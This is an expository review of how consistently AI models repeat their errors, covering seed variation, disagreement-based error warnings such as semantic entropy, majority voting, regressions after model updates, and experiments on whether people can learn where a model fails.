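Studies that train larger models with several seeds mostly report only scores. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), eight training runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model gave widely varying accuracy on many benchmarks, even when the data order stayed the same. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found much less variation in the average over several benchmarks, where three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. The two results may not conflict, because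 an average over many questions is expected to vary less, as more of the changes between right and wrong answers cancel out.

Van der Wal and colleagues also mention ten copies of Meta's Llama-2-7B that another team trained with different seeds but did not release. No public experiment appears to have retrained a frontier model from scratch many times. Even much smaller models can require too much computing to retrain repeatedly. The 3-billion-parameter experiments in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* used about 1.07 trillion training tokens, too many for the researchers to repeat every experiment.

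### Repeating only the fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes less compute to repeat than full training, and many organisations fine-tune an existing model instead of training their own. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned only one model, RoBERTa-large (a 2019 successor to BERT), using five seeds on each of 13 tasks. They report average accuracy and the share of inputs that two runs both got right, which together determine the repeat-failure rate. The table shows five of the tasks.

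| Task | Accuracy | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Repeat-failure rate | Rate expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 85.1% | 0.2 | 83% | 15% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 94.5% | 0.2 | 71% | 5% |
| WiC (does a word have the same meaning in two sentences?) | 68.4% | 2.8 | 67% | 32% |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 79.0% | 12.2 | 43% | 21% |
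| COPA (choosing a cause or effect) | 73.2% | 12.8 | 40% | 27% |

On the first three tasks, most failures repeated with a new seed. The low rates for MultiRC and COPA may come from runs in which fine-tuning failed. For example, four COPA runs at about 80% accuracy and one at about 48% would produce the average and standard deviation in the table, and 48% is close to the 50% expected from guessing between COPA's two options. If so, failures would repeat more often between two successful runs than the rates in the table indicate.

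A much newer model showed a similar drop. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of 1,000 Greek questions. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the training data or method, so they withdrew five conclusions.

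Independent errors can't explain a gap this large. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of about 74%, they would give a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points, but the three scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points. (The limit is approximate because the test doesn't weight every question equally.) Three runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that the true value could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

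Most of the drop came from the logic questions, where the model had to judge whether statements were true, false or unknown. Its score on them fell from 56.2 to 35.6. If the test's three subjects count equally, that accounts for 6.9 of the 7.5 points between the first two runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report that one change of seed cut the share of true statements the model recognised from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" instead.

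The weak run also left out the requested answer line on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so part of the drop may be due to its answer format. Other behaviour hardly changed: all three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning lengths were between 132 and 152 words.

These failures were concentrated in one type of question, unlike the scattered ones in Jordan's experiment. That makes them easier to detect after retraining, since a short test of true statements would have revealed them.

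## Using disagreement between answers as a warning

People who rely on a model usually have no answer key, but they can ask the same question several times and compare the answers. When the model gets a question wrong only some of the time, its answers will often differ, which warns the user of a possible error. The user gets no warning when the model gives the same wrong answer each time.

Suppose the three hypothetical models with 80% accuracy answer each of 100 questions five times. The most common answer counts, and any disagreement among the five raises an alarm. The average results would be:

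| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with an alarm | All alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 67 |
| C | 20 | 9 | 19 |

The alarm catches none of Model A's errors. It catches nearly all of Model B's errors, but it also goes off for most of Model B's right answers. For Model C, it catches about half of the errors, and about half of the alarms are false.

### Comparing meanings instead of words

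When a model answers in its own words, someone has to decide which answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, did this in three steps:

1. **Sampling.** The model answers the question ten times at temperature 1.
2. **Clustering.** A second language model judges whether one answer implies another, given the question. Two answers go into the same cluster if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.
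3. **Calculating the entropy.** If P(c) is the probability of cluster c, then

semantic entropy = −sum of P(c) × ln P(c)

The result is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as the answers spread over more meanings. P(c) is calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answers. For services that don't reveal these probabilities, a simpler version uses the share of answers in each cluster and works about as well.

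The method is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. When asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, one model sometimes named the right protein mutation and sometimes a different one.

The performance measure was the AUC, which is the chance that a wrong answer scores higher than a right one. Guessing gives 0.5. The discrimination score for agents is the same measure. Semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treats every rephrasing as a different answer. Clustering can also raise false alarms. In one case, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers for the launch date of a television service.

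Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations are a main type of error, because semantic entropy beat methods that can also detect other types. But to induce confabulations, they withheld the reference passages that came with some of the questions, so such errors may be less common in ordinary use. They say semantic entropy doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong.

### Five answers from four models

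Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, tested a simpler score that they call answer instability. They gave 130 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, for a total of 520 prompt-model pairs. Fifty prompts came from GSM8K, 50 came from MMLU, and 30 were instructions with a constraint, such as writing a sentence about the weather without any digits.

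Each model answered each prompt five times at temperature 0.7. A program extracted the final number or letter from each response, and the score is the entropy of the five results. The score is 0 if all five agree, 0.50 if one differs from the other four, and 0.67 if they split three to two. The most common answer counts as the model's answer.

All five answers agreed in 421 cases, and 40 of these were wrong (9.5%). Of the other 99 cases, 61 were wrong (61.6%). Disagreement flagged 61 of the 101 errors, along with 38 correct answers. A user who accepted only unanimous answers would have raised accuracy from 80.6% to 90.5% but left 19% of the prompts unanswered. Even one differing answer was a strong warning, since the accuracies that Arana and colleagues report for different cut-offs imply that roughly 37 of the 69 answers with a four-to-one majority were wrong.

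The AUC was between 0.75 and 0.80 for three of the models and 0.64 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o made few errors, so its true AUC could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.77. By task, the AUC was 0.963 for the constraints, 0.680 for GSM8K and 0.656 for MMLU.

The high figure for the constraints is less useful than it looks, because the "answer" compared across the five attempts was the result of a program that checked whether the text met the constraint. Anyone who can run that program already knows which texts are wrong, so they don't need disagreement as a warning.

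Without the constraint tasks, the overall result is much weaker. An error on which all five attempts agree can at best tie with a right answer, so an AUC of 0.963 means the attempts disagreed on at least 28 of the 30 constraint errors. That leaves at most 33 flagged errors out of 71 on GSM8K and MMLU, so disagreement missed more than half of the errors on these ordinary questions.

Arana and colleagues also conclude that their score performs as well as semantic entropy. But their version of semantic entropy grouped answers by exact match, which they acknowledge makes it functionally the same as their own score on these tasks. The comparison shows only that clustering answers by meaning is unnecessary when the answers are numbers or letters.

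Finally, they had the models reason step by step whenever the five answers disagreed. They report that accuracy rose to 92.3%, and to 100% when the models reasoned step by step on every prompt. The 100% figure is hard to believe, because GPT-4o-mini would have gone from 60% to 100% on the MMLU questions. The researchers suggest that easy tasks pushed up the average, but an average of 100% means the models made no errors on the hard tasks either. A mistake in marking the new answers seems more likely.

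### Do detectors find errors or inconsistency?

The experiment by Ganesh and colleagues appears to contradict the idea that uncertainty reveals errors. They tested four error detectors on the same 16 open models whose answers they had sorted into consistent and inconsistent ones by reordering or rewording the prompts:

- **Perplexity** measures how unlikely the model finds the words of its chosen answer.
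- **Entropy** measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options.
- **Surprisal** compares the model's internal representation of the question with and without the answer.
- **SelfCheck** asks the model whether the answer is correct and takes the probability of "Yes".

For each model, they averaged a detector's scores separately over the right and wrong answers, then compared the 16 pairs of averages with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test ranks the 16 differences by size, ignoring their sign, and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. If the detector's scores are unrelated to correctness, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the two sums should be similar. The p-value is the chance, in that case, of sums at least as unequal as those observed. The researchers then repeated the test with consistent and inconsistent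 answers instead.

The table counts the detectors with a p-value below 0.05.

| Benchmark | Separates right from wrong | Separates consistent from inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Med-HALT | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Ganesh and colleagues go too far in concluding that the detectors find inconsistency, not incorrectness. Half of the twelve tests for correctness were also significant. On Wiki-FACTOR, SelfCheck did better at separating right from wrong (p = 0.001) than consistent from inconsistent (p = 0.058).

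The researchers warn that the detectors may predict errors better than these tests suggest, because averaging discards the individual scores. Averaging can also make a detector look better than it is. If wrong answers scored 0.51 on average and right ones 0.50 in all 16 models, the p-value would be tiny, but the score would be almost useless for judging any single answer.

The researchers repeated the analysis with a looser definition of a consistent answer. This shouldn't affect the tests for correctness, but for unexplained reasons only four of the twelve remained significant, and the p-value for perplexity on Med-HALT rose from below 0.001 to 0.072.

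### Why both results can be true

None of the four detectors separated right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, where most errors are persistent, but three did on Med-HALT, which has many more unstable errors. Unlike these detectors, semantic entropy compares repeated answers, but it also does poorly on TruthfulQA because models state common misconceptions with confidence. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUC of only 0.58 for it there.

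Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated the two types of error. They took wrong answers from four open models on science and trivia questions and sampled 15 more answers to each question. If all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer, they called the error self-consistent. Semantic entropy detected errors that varied with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, and self-consistent errors with an AUC of 0.36 to 0.54. The low figures follow almost directly from the definition, because an error that never varies has an entropy of about zero, while some right answers vary and so score higher.

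They also compared models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Disagreement would then expose a smaller share of a better model's errors. The models date from 2024, so this may not hold for current ones.

### Other signals for persistent errors

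*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests that the probability a model assigns to its own words could in principle reveal errors that it always repeats. In tests by Tan and colleagues, this signal had an AUC of only 0.46 to 0.63 for such errors.

Checking a model's confidence in a single answer can also miss errors that resampling would catch. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that chose option D on a common-sense question with apparently complete certainty. The right answer was B, and five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. The certainty and the samples probably came from different settings, since a model that was completely certain of D would have chosen it all five times.

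Using a second model is more promising. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues trained a small network to recognise errors from a model's internal activity as it processed an answer. Adding a second model's internal activity raised the network's AUC for self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. The method needs a set of answers already marked right or wrong and access to the internal activity of at least one model.

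The gene-selection experiment in *When Stability Fails* is an extreme case of stable but wrong output. On a task with borderline results, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 each repeated its own list exactly in all ten runs. Gemini's list matched the reference, which came from a standard statistical program. GPT-5.2's list had an overlap score of 0.14, which means it shared about 5 of the 20 genes with the reference, and Claude's list shared none.

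Rerunning any one of these models would have made its list look reliable. Comparing the three lists would have shown that at least two were wrong, but not which ones.

Claude's result may reflect a fault in the setup. It also scored zero on a simple filtering task that the other two models did perfectly, and in another task it returned 20 genes per run that weren't in the table, which could happen if it never received the table. If so, checking for disagreement between runs would have missed that problem too, because its answers were perfectly consistent.

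### Rewording the question before answering

Another approach is to have the model reword the question. *Same Question, Different Answers* prompted seven models to write several paraphrases of a SimpleQA question and then give a single answer with all the wordings in view. The models could say that they didn't know.

| Model | Correct, before and after | Incorrect, before and after | Share of attempted answers that were correct |
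|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 45% → 49% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 19% → 15% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 9% → 10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 17% → 5% |

The researchers counted only correct answers and reported that six of the seven models improved. But GPT-3.5-turbo gave about nine additional wrong answers for each additional right one, because it stopped abstaining on about a third of the questions. GPT-4o, the only model that got worse by this measure, gave fewer right and fewer wrong answers, but a larger share of its answers were right.

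For most of the models, then, the main effect was that they answered more often. GPT-4.1 is the clearest exception, gaining 2.4 points of correct answers with almost no increase in wrong ones. The method also removes the warning that rewording could provide, because the model never answers the wordings separately and nobody can see whether its answers would have differed.

### When a majority vote helps

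A majority vote combines separate answers to the same question. If each answer is either correct or the same wrong answer, voting helps only when the probability p of a correct answer is above one half. With five answers, the majority is right 94% of the time if p = 0.8 and 68% if p = 0.6, but only 32% if p = 0.4 and 6% if p = 0.2. With more answers, these figures move closer to 100% or 0%. A vote therefore corrects occasional errors but makes frequent ones more likely. It raises Model B's accuracy from 80% to 94% but doesn't help Model A, or Model C, whose unstable questions have p = 0.5.

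When wrong answers differ from one another, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. If a model is right 40% of the time and splits the rest evenly between four wrong answers, its most common answer over enough runs will usually be right.

*Same Question, Different Answers* reports that voting across different wordings of a question helped GPT-3.5 on an easy test but hurt it on a hard one. On GSM8K, the vote corrected 36.7% of the model's wrong answers and replaced 6.9% of its right answers with wrong ones, so accuracy rose from 80.6% to 82.1%. On SimpleQA, the vote corrected only 1.6% of the wrong answers and replaced 41.5% of the right ones, so accuracy fell from 9.1% to 6.8%.

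The SimpleQA vote counted the marking labels instead of the answers, so a user couldn't run it, and all the different wrong answers were counted together. The vote also cut the share of incorrect answers from 36.5% to 26.6%, because "not attempted" often won. A user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one may accept losing a few right answers for that reduction.

### Predicting failure from the question alone

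All of these methods need at least one answer from the model. A prediction from the wording alone would take less computation and would let the user rephrase the question before asking it. Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, built a test of such predictions from 11,469 trivia and multi-step questions. Two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo, wrote nine rewordings of each question, and the task is to predict whether a model will answer a given wording correctly. A method could do well on this task just by recognising hard questions, without being able to predict whether rewording will change the outcome.

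Even so, the methods did poorly. When asked whether it could answer a question, Llama nearly always output "yes". On the trivia questions, the best method, a classifier trained on other questions from the same set, correctly predicted whether a model would fail about 66% of the time. Always predicting failure would have been correct about 55% of the time for one model and 52% for the other.

On the multi-step questions, the best method scored 71%, but always predicting failure would have scored about 88%, because the models answered so few of these questions correctly. The wordings the method selected were still about twice as likely as average to get a right answer, so it was of some use.

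Razavi and colleagues also found that rewordings closer to the original question were more likely to succeed. They suggest that the models may have seen the original questions in training. If so, a rewording's similarity to the original would be a poor guide to success on new questions, which have no version the models have already seen.

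## Can people learn where a model fails?

Someone who has used a model for long enough may know where it goes wrong without needing a warning. How well this can work depends on how stable the failures are. Suppose a user knows the success probability p of every input. The best strategy is to predict success when p is above one half and failure when it is below. Over a whole test, the share of correct predictions is then

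prediction ceiling = mean of max(p, 1 − p)

For the hypothetical Models A, B and C, the ceiling is 100%, 80% and 90%, respectively. With Model B, success is the best prediction on every input, so even a perfectly informed user would never predict a failure.

Most users know much less than this. A user who has seen one earlier run and predicts the same result for every input will be right on a fraction 1 − D of them. That is 100% for Model A, 90% for Model C and 68% for Model B. The 68% is worse than the user would do by predicting success every time.

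The disagreement rate D also sets bounds on the ceiling. Even the best prediction is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, and this is always between p(1 − p) and 2p(1 − p). The ceiling is therefore between 1 − D and 1 − D/2, so it can be estimated for some of the experiments described earlier.

| Experiment | Correct when always predicting success | Ceiling for someone who knows every p |
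|---|---|---|
| Rane's Qwen3 model, restarted at temperature zero | 86% | 98.6% to 99.3% |
| GPT-5.5 as an agent on GAIA, repeated | 63% | 75% to 88% |
| Jordan's image networks, retrained | 94.4% | 95.8% to 97.9% |

Someone who knew which inputs Rane's model fails on could prevent nearly all of its wrong predictions. For Jordan's networks, knowing every p would add at most 3.5 points, because so many of their failures shift to different inputs when the network is retrained.

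### When to rely on an answer

Predicting the more likely outcome isn't always the best guide to action, because a wrong answer may cost far more than a check. Let g be what the user saves by accepting a right answer unchecked, and l what they lose by accepting a wrong one. Accepting pays on average if pg is greater than (1 − p)l, or

p > l/(g + l)

If a right answer saves 4 cents and a wrong one costs 16 cents, the user breaks even when an answer has an 80% chance of being right (16/20), so they should check any answer with more than a 20% chance of being wrong.

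At these prices, a user who accepts all 100 answers from any of the three hypothetical models earns nothing on average, since 80 right answers bring in $3.20 and 20 wrong ones cost $3.20. A user who knows p for every input earns $3.20 with Model A by checking the 20 bad inputs, and $2.80 with Model C by checking the 10 hopeless inputs and the 20 uncertain ones. With Model B they still earn nothing, because every input is exactly at the threshold.

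### Learning the mistakes of an AI called Marvin

In an experiment by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), reported in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, people play a game in which they decide whether objects on an assembly line are defective. The objects vary in shape, size and colour, and an AI called Marvin recommends an answer for each one. A player who accepts the recommendation gains 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong. The player can instead press a "compute" button, which always gives the right answer but earns nothing.

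The researchers generated the correct answers at random, so players couldn't work them out and could earn money only by learning when Marvin fails. Players saw the result after every choice. The researchers hired 25 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for each version of the game and excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. This may also have removed people who tried and failed to learn, which would make learning look easier than it is.

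In the simplest versions, Marvin failed on exactly the objects that fitted a rule. Players' choices moved closer to the best possible ones as they gained experience. For one player, Marvin failed on all small circles. The player first learned to reject small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and later accepted a small red one again by mistake. After that, the player rejected every small circle and made no more mistakes.

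Bansal and colleagues varied the rule in three ways:

- **Number of alternatives.** Players scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination (such as red squares) than on either of two (red squares or small circles).
- **Number of visible features.** Scores generally fell as the objects had more features, since more features allow more possible rules.
- **Randomness.** Marvin sometimes succeeded on objects that fitted the rule, or sometimes failed on objects that didn't.

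The results for randomness are the most relevant to unstable failures. When Marvin failed on 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule but never on the others, the share of players choosing the best action still rose to 100% over time. But when Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and on 15% of the rest, the share stayed close to 50% throughout, as it would if players chose between the two buttons at random.

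The prediction ceiling can't explain such a poor result, because a player who knew the rule could predict Marvin's success or failure correctly 85% of the time. But the incentive to learn was also weaker. Accepting Marvin's answer on a case outside the rule earned 4 cents when Marvin never failed there, but only 1 cent on average when it failed 15% of the time (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). Players who gave up and always pressed "compute" therefore lost little.

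Bansal and colleagues also report that in the 70% version, fewer than half of the players trusted Marvin on many rounds when it was right. They take this as a sign that randomness made it harder to trust Marvin and learn the rule. But in this version Marvin was always right when the objects didn't fit the rule, and had only a 30% chance of being right when they did. Even a player who had learned the rule perfectly would therefore have rejected Marvin's right answers on rounds where the objects fitted it.

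Failures that look random to a user may not be random. Two inputs can differ in ways that affect the model's output but that the user can't see. The model might then fail on one every time and never on the other, while the user sees identical inputs with different outcomes. Asking again would not help in that case, though it would if the model's answers to the same input varied.

A similar experiment on explanations suggests that people learn poorly from a pattern with exceptions. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants used an AI's explanations to predict its decisions and got feedback after each prediction. When the explanations were always correct, average accuracy was clearly above chance by the seventh trial. When they were correct 85%, 70% or 55% of the time, average accuracy was never clearly above chance during training. However, participants were predicting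 what the AI would decide, not whether its decisions were right.

### An update can undo what users have learned

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal's group used a similar game to test what happens when the AI changes after players have learned its mistakes. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers replaced an AI that was right 80% of the time with one that was right 85% of the time. Players' results improved after a compatible update, which added no errors where the old AI had been right, but got worse after an incompatible one, even though the new AI was more accurate.

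At the Marvin game's prices, a player who had learned which 20 of 100 inputs the old version fails would earn $3.20 by accepting the other 80. If the new version fails on 15 inputs, all among the old 20, the player would still earn $3.20, and could earn $3.40 after learning which five now work. But if all 15 failures are among the 80 trusted inputs, accepting the same 80 would earn only 20 cents, because 65 right answers bring in $2.60 and 15 wrong ones cost $2.40.

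The researchers also simulated updates in three real fields and found that compatibility could be low when they trained a classifier on more data. They propose penalising new errors during retraining, which lets developers give up some accuracy for greater compatibility.

### Answers that language models lose in an update

Updates to language models also turn some right answers into wrong ones, changes that engineers call negative flips. *MUSCLE* (2024) found them in updates to several model families, including Llama and Phi, and found more of them when the gain in performance was small. The highest rates warrant caution because they were for summaries, where the study measured quality on a continuous scale, so even a slight drop could count as a negative flip.

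*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) covers six updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose in every update, by 4 to 29 points. But in five of the six, the new model failed on 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 HumanEval programming problems that the old one had solved.

Sheng and Lu tested whether the old model's confidence in its right answers predicted which ones an update would lose. On MMLU-Pro, low confidence distinguished lost answers from kept ones with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.84 for the same five updates. On HumanEval, the AUC was only 0.44 to 0.64, mostly little better than guessing. In the sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, the old model tended to be more confident in the MMLU-Pro answers that were lost (AUC 0.30).

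On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence was a better guide to which correct answers had been lost in the update, but mostly for someone who already knew which questions the old model got right. Among those questions, confidence separated lost answers from kept ones with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85. Over all questions, its AUC for finding lost answers was only 0.59 to 0.63. Knowing where the old model was right is therefore still of some use after an update, because only those answers could have been lost.

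Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of inputs back to the old model. This recovered some lost answers but gave up some of the new model's improvements. Only one of the three cases they discuss in detail had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on HumanEval (three of 164 problems).

They took one answer per model at temperature zero, so some of the flips may have been on questions where both versions were unstable. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) instead asked each version the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times at temperature 0.7. Accuracy rose from 37.0% for Llama 3 to 38.6% for Llama 3.1, and from 44.9% for Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% for Qwen 3.

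To decide which questions had really changed, Cacioli adapted the Reliable Change Index, which psychologists use to judge whether a patient has improved by more than measurement error. The index divides the change in a question's success rate by a typical error for all questions. By this measure, Qwen improved on 306 questions and got worse on 254, together 28% of the test, although its average score rose by only 2.8 points.

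The threshold is too low for unstable questions. For both pairs of models, a difference of two right answers out of ten was enough to count as reliable. If both versions had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, chance alone would produce a difference of two or more about half the time.

But this problem can explain only a small part of the Qwen result. The median shift in success rate among the 560 changed questions was 90 percentage points. About 470 of them (84%) shifted by at least 40 points, which rarely happens by chance. Many of the old version's persistent failures disappeared in the update, and many new ones appeared.

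The results for Llama are less clear, because the paper gives two different totals for the changed questions, 426 and 591. Cacioli also compared the counts with a chance baseline and concluded that the number of questions on which Qwen got worse, 254, could have arisen by chance. However, the baseline appears to swap the two versions' results at random for each question, which would split the 560 changes about evenly between improvements and losses. Losses would then exceed 299, the limit Cacioli reports, only about one time in 20. A count of 254 therefore shows that losses did not outnumber improvements, but not that the losses were due to chance.

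In Cacioli's separate test at temperature zero, the outcome changed between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 on 329 of 1,997 questions, or 16.5%. If the accuracies were the same as at temperature 0.7, Llama 3.1 failed on about 86% of the questions that Llama 3 got wrong, compared with 61% expected by chance. Based on Cacioli's figures for how consistently Llama 3 answered each question, it would repeat about 92% of its own failures if asked again at temperature 0.7.

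Testing once at temperature zero missed 179 of the 425 questions that the index classed as changed. It flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of those had not changed according to the index. Cacioli's abstract describes these 83 as 25% of the unchanged questions, but they are 25% of the flagged questions and only about 5% of the unchanged ones.

The changes also differed by subject. In the Llama update, more physics questions got worse than improved, while economics, law and psychology improved on balance. In the Qwen update, law got worse and the other three improved. A user who had learned which subjects to trust a model on might therefore need to learn again after an update, and could not have predicted the change in one model family from experience with the other.

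### Generalising from a few answers

No one can test a model on every question they might ask, so people extrapolate from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people do this. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks.

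For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT to find pairs that would change people's estimates and used more of them in later rounds. BERT's predictions suggest that people react more to errors than to right answers. On average, BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

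People's expectations were often wrong, and their mistakes would be hard to avoid. When people saw Llama-2 70B correctly work out where one football player ended up after a series of swaps, they became more confident that it could answer a nearly identical question about another player, but it got that question wrong. They also expected a model that had solved an economics problem to do basic arithmetic correctly, and it didn't.

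Vafa and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a more capable model leads to worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. If users correctly limit the first model to arithmetic but trust the second with all mathematics, they will get more wrong answers from the second.

To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored how well people's estimated beliefs matched the answers of eight models. They weighted wrong answers by how confident a user would need to be before relying on the model, the same rule as the 80% threshold in Marvin's game. GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) at a 50% threshold but lowest (0.379) at a 99% threshold, where the much weaker Alpaca scored highest (0.392).

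Vafa and colleagues offer weak evidence for their conclusion that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on people's confidence in the questions a model gets wrong. The reported scores imply that this confidence averages a little over 60% for all eight models, and GPT-4 and Alpaca differ by only about one percentage point. The score also adjusts for how many errors a model makes, so it doesn't show that people would receive more wrong answers from GPT-4. The beliefs were BERT's predictions and didn't come directly from people who had used these models.

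Other experiments identify assumptions that could mislead people. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that people assume the tasks humans find difficult are also difficult for an AI. They therefore infer too much from a failure on a task that is easy for humans, which can lead them to adopt AI when they shouldn't or avoid it when it would help. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

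A more recent experiment found weaker evidence that people's reliance on an AI depends on which tasks it fails. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new tasks, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

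The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams led to slightly lower bids than errors on hard ones (23 cents compared with 25), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

People lowered their bids only slightly as the error rate rose. If they had expected the success rates they had just seen and cared only about average earnings, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents instead of six. Part of the gap may arise because people had to write their own prompts, which takes effort and could fail for other reasons. The average bid doesn't show whether people had learned to bid less on the diagrams the tool got wrong. Anthis and colleagues suggest that future experiments vary how easy the pattern of errors is to learn.

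### Teaching people a model's weak subjects

Users may not have to discover a model's weaknesses themselves if someone can describe them. Mozannar and colleagues tried teaching people where GPT-3.5-turbo fails on MMLU, but this did not improve the answers people gave with the model's help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) argue in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* that this was the wrong measure, because someone may recognise that the model is likely to be wrong and still be unable to answer the question without it.

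A repeat of the study tested whether 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends, could predict when the model would fail. Each participant said whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions, studied descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and then judged the same questions again. Of the 20 participants, 18 improved.

The average improvement hides large differences between subjects:

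| Type of question | Correct predictions before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Matching none of the taught weaknesses | 0% | 63% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Stringham and colleagues think participants did worse on some subjects because they applied a description to questions it didn't fit. One of the largest improvements was on questions that matched none of the taught weaknesses, so recognising those weaknesses can't explain all the gain. All participants received the teaching, so the study can't separate its effect from that of seeing the questions a second time. The study also doesn't show whether participants could apply what they had learned to new questions.

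The researchers also asked how much of a model's error people could learn to avoid this way. They counted a subject or skill as worth teaching if the model got at least a third of the questions on it wrong. On MathCAMPS, a set of school mathematics problems sorted by skill, five skills met this threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For the more accurate GPT-4o, only one skill did, and it accounted for 11.2% of the errors.

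The study left out one skill with an accuracy of 0% because that score was so far from the others. Unless the zero came from a marking error, this skill would have been the easiest weakness to teach people, because the model always got it wrong.

### Showing users several answers

Software could also show people how much a model's answers vary. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) tested this by displaying several responses to the same request, and found no significant effect on how trustworthy or reliable people considered the system. In interviews, though, participants said they compared the responses to check them. Disagreement between responses did not always put them off, and some seemed to value different views on subjective questions.

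People notice when a model contradicts itself. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) quotes a ChatGPT user who trusted it less because it didn't answer simple questions consistently. The study identified explanations, sources and inconsistencies as three features of a response likely to affect how much people rely on it. But a user can lose trust in a model as a whole without learning which of its answers are wrong.

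### Single inputs and kinds of input

Most of these experiments test whether people can learn which kinds of input a model fails on, such as small circles or statistics questions, while the repeat-failure rate measures failures on single inputs. A high rate helps someone who asks the same questions repeatedly, but someone who always asks new ones can benefit only if the failures belong to a kind they can recognise.

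Even perfectly stable failures may be impossible to learn in this sense. Suppose Model A's 100 inputs belong to five kinds of 20 inputs each. If all 20 failures are on inputs of one kind, a user who knows the failure rate of each kind can predict every outcome. If each kind has four failures, every kind has a failure rate of 20%, and a user who knows only these rates can do no better than always predict success, even though the same inputs fail every time.

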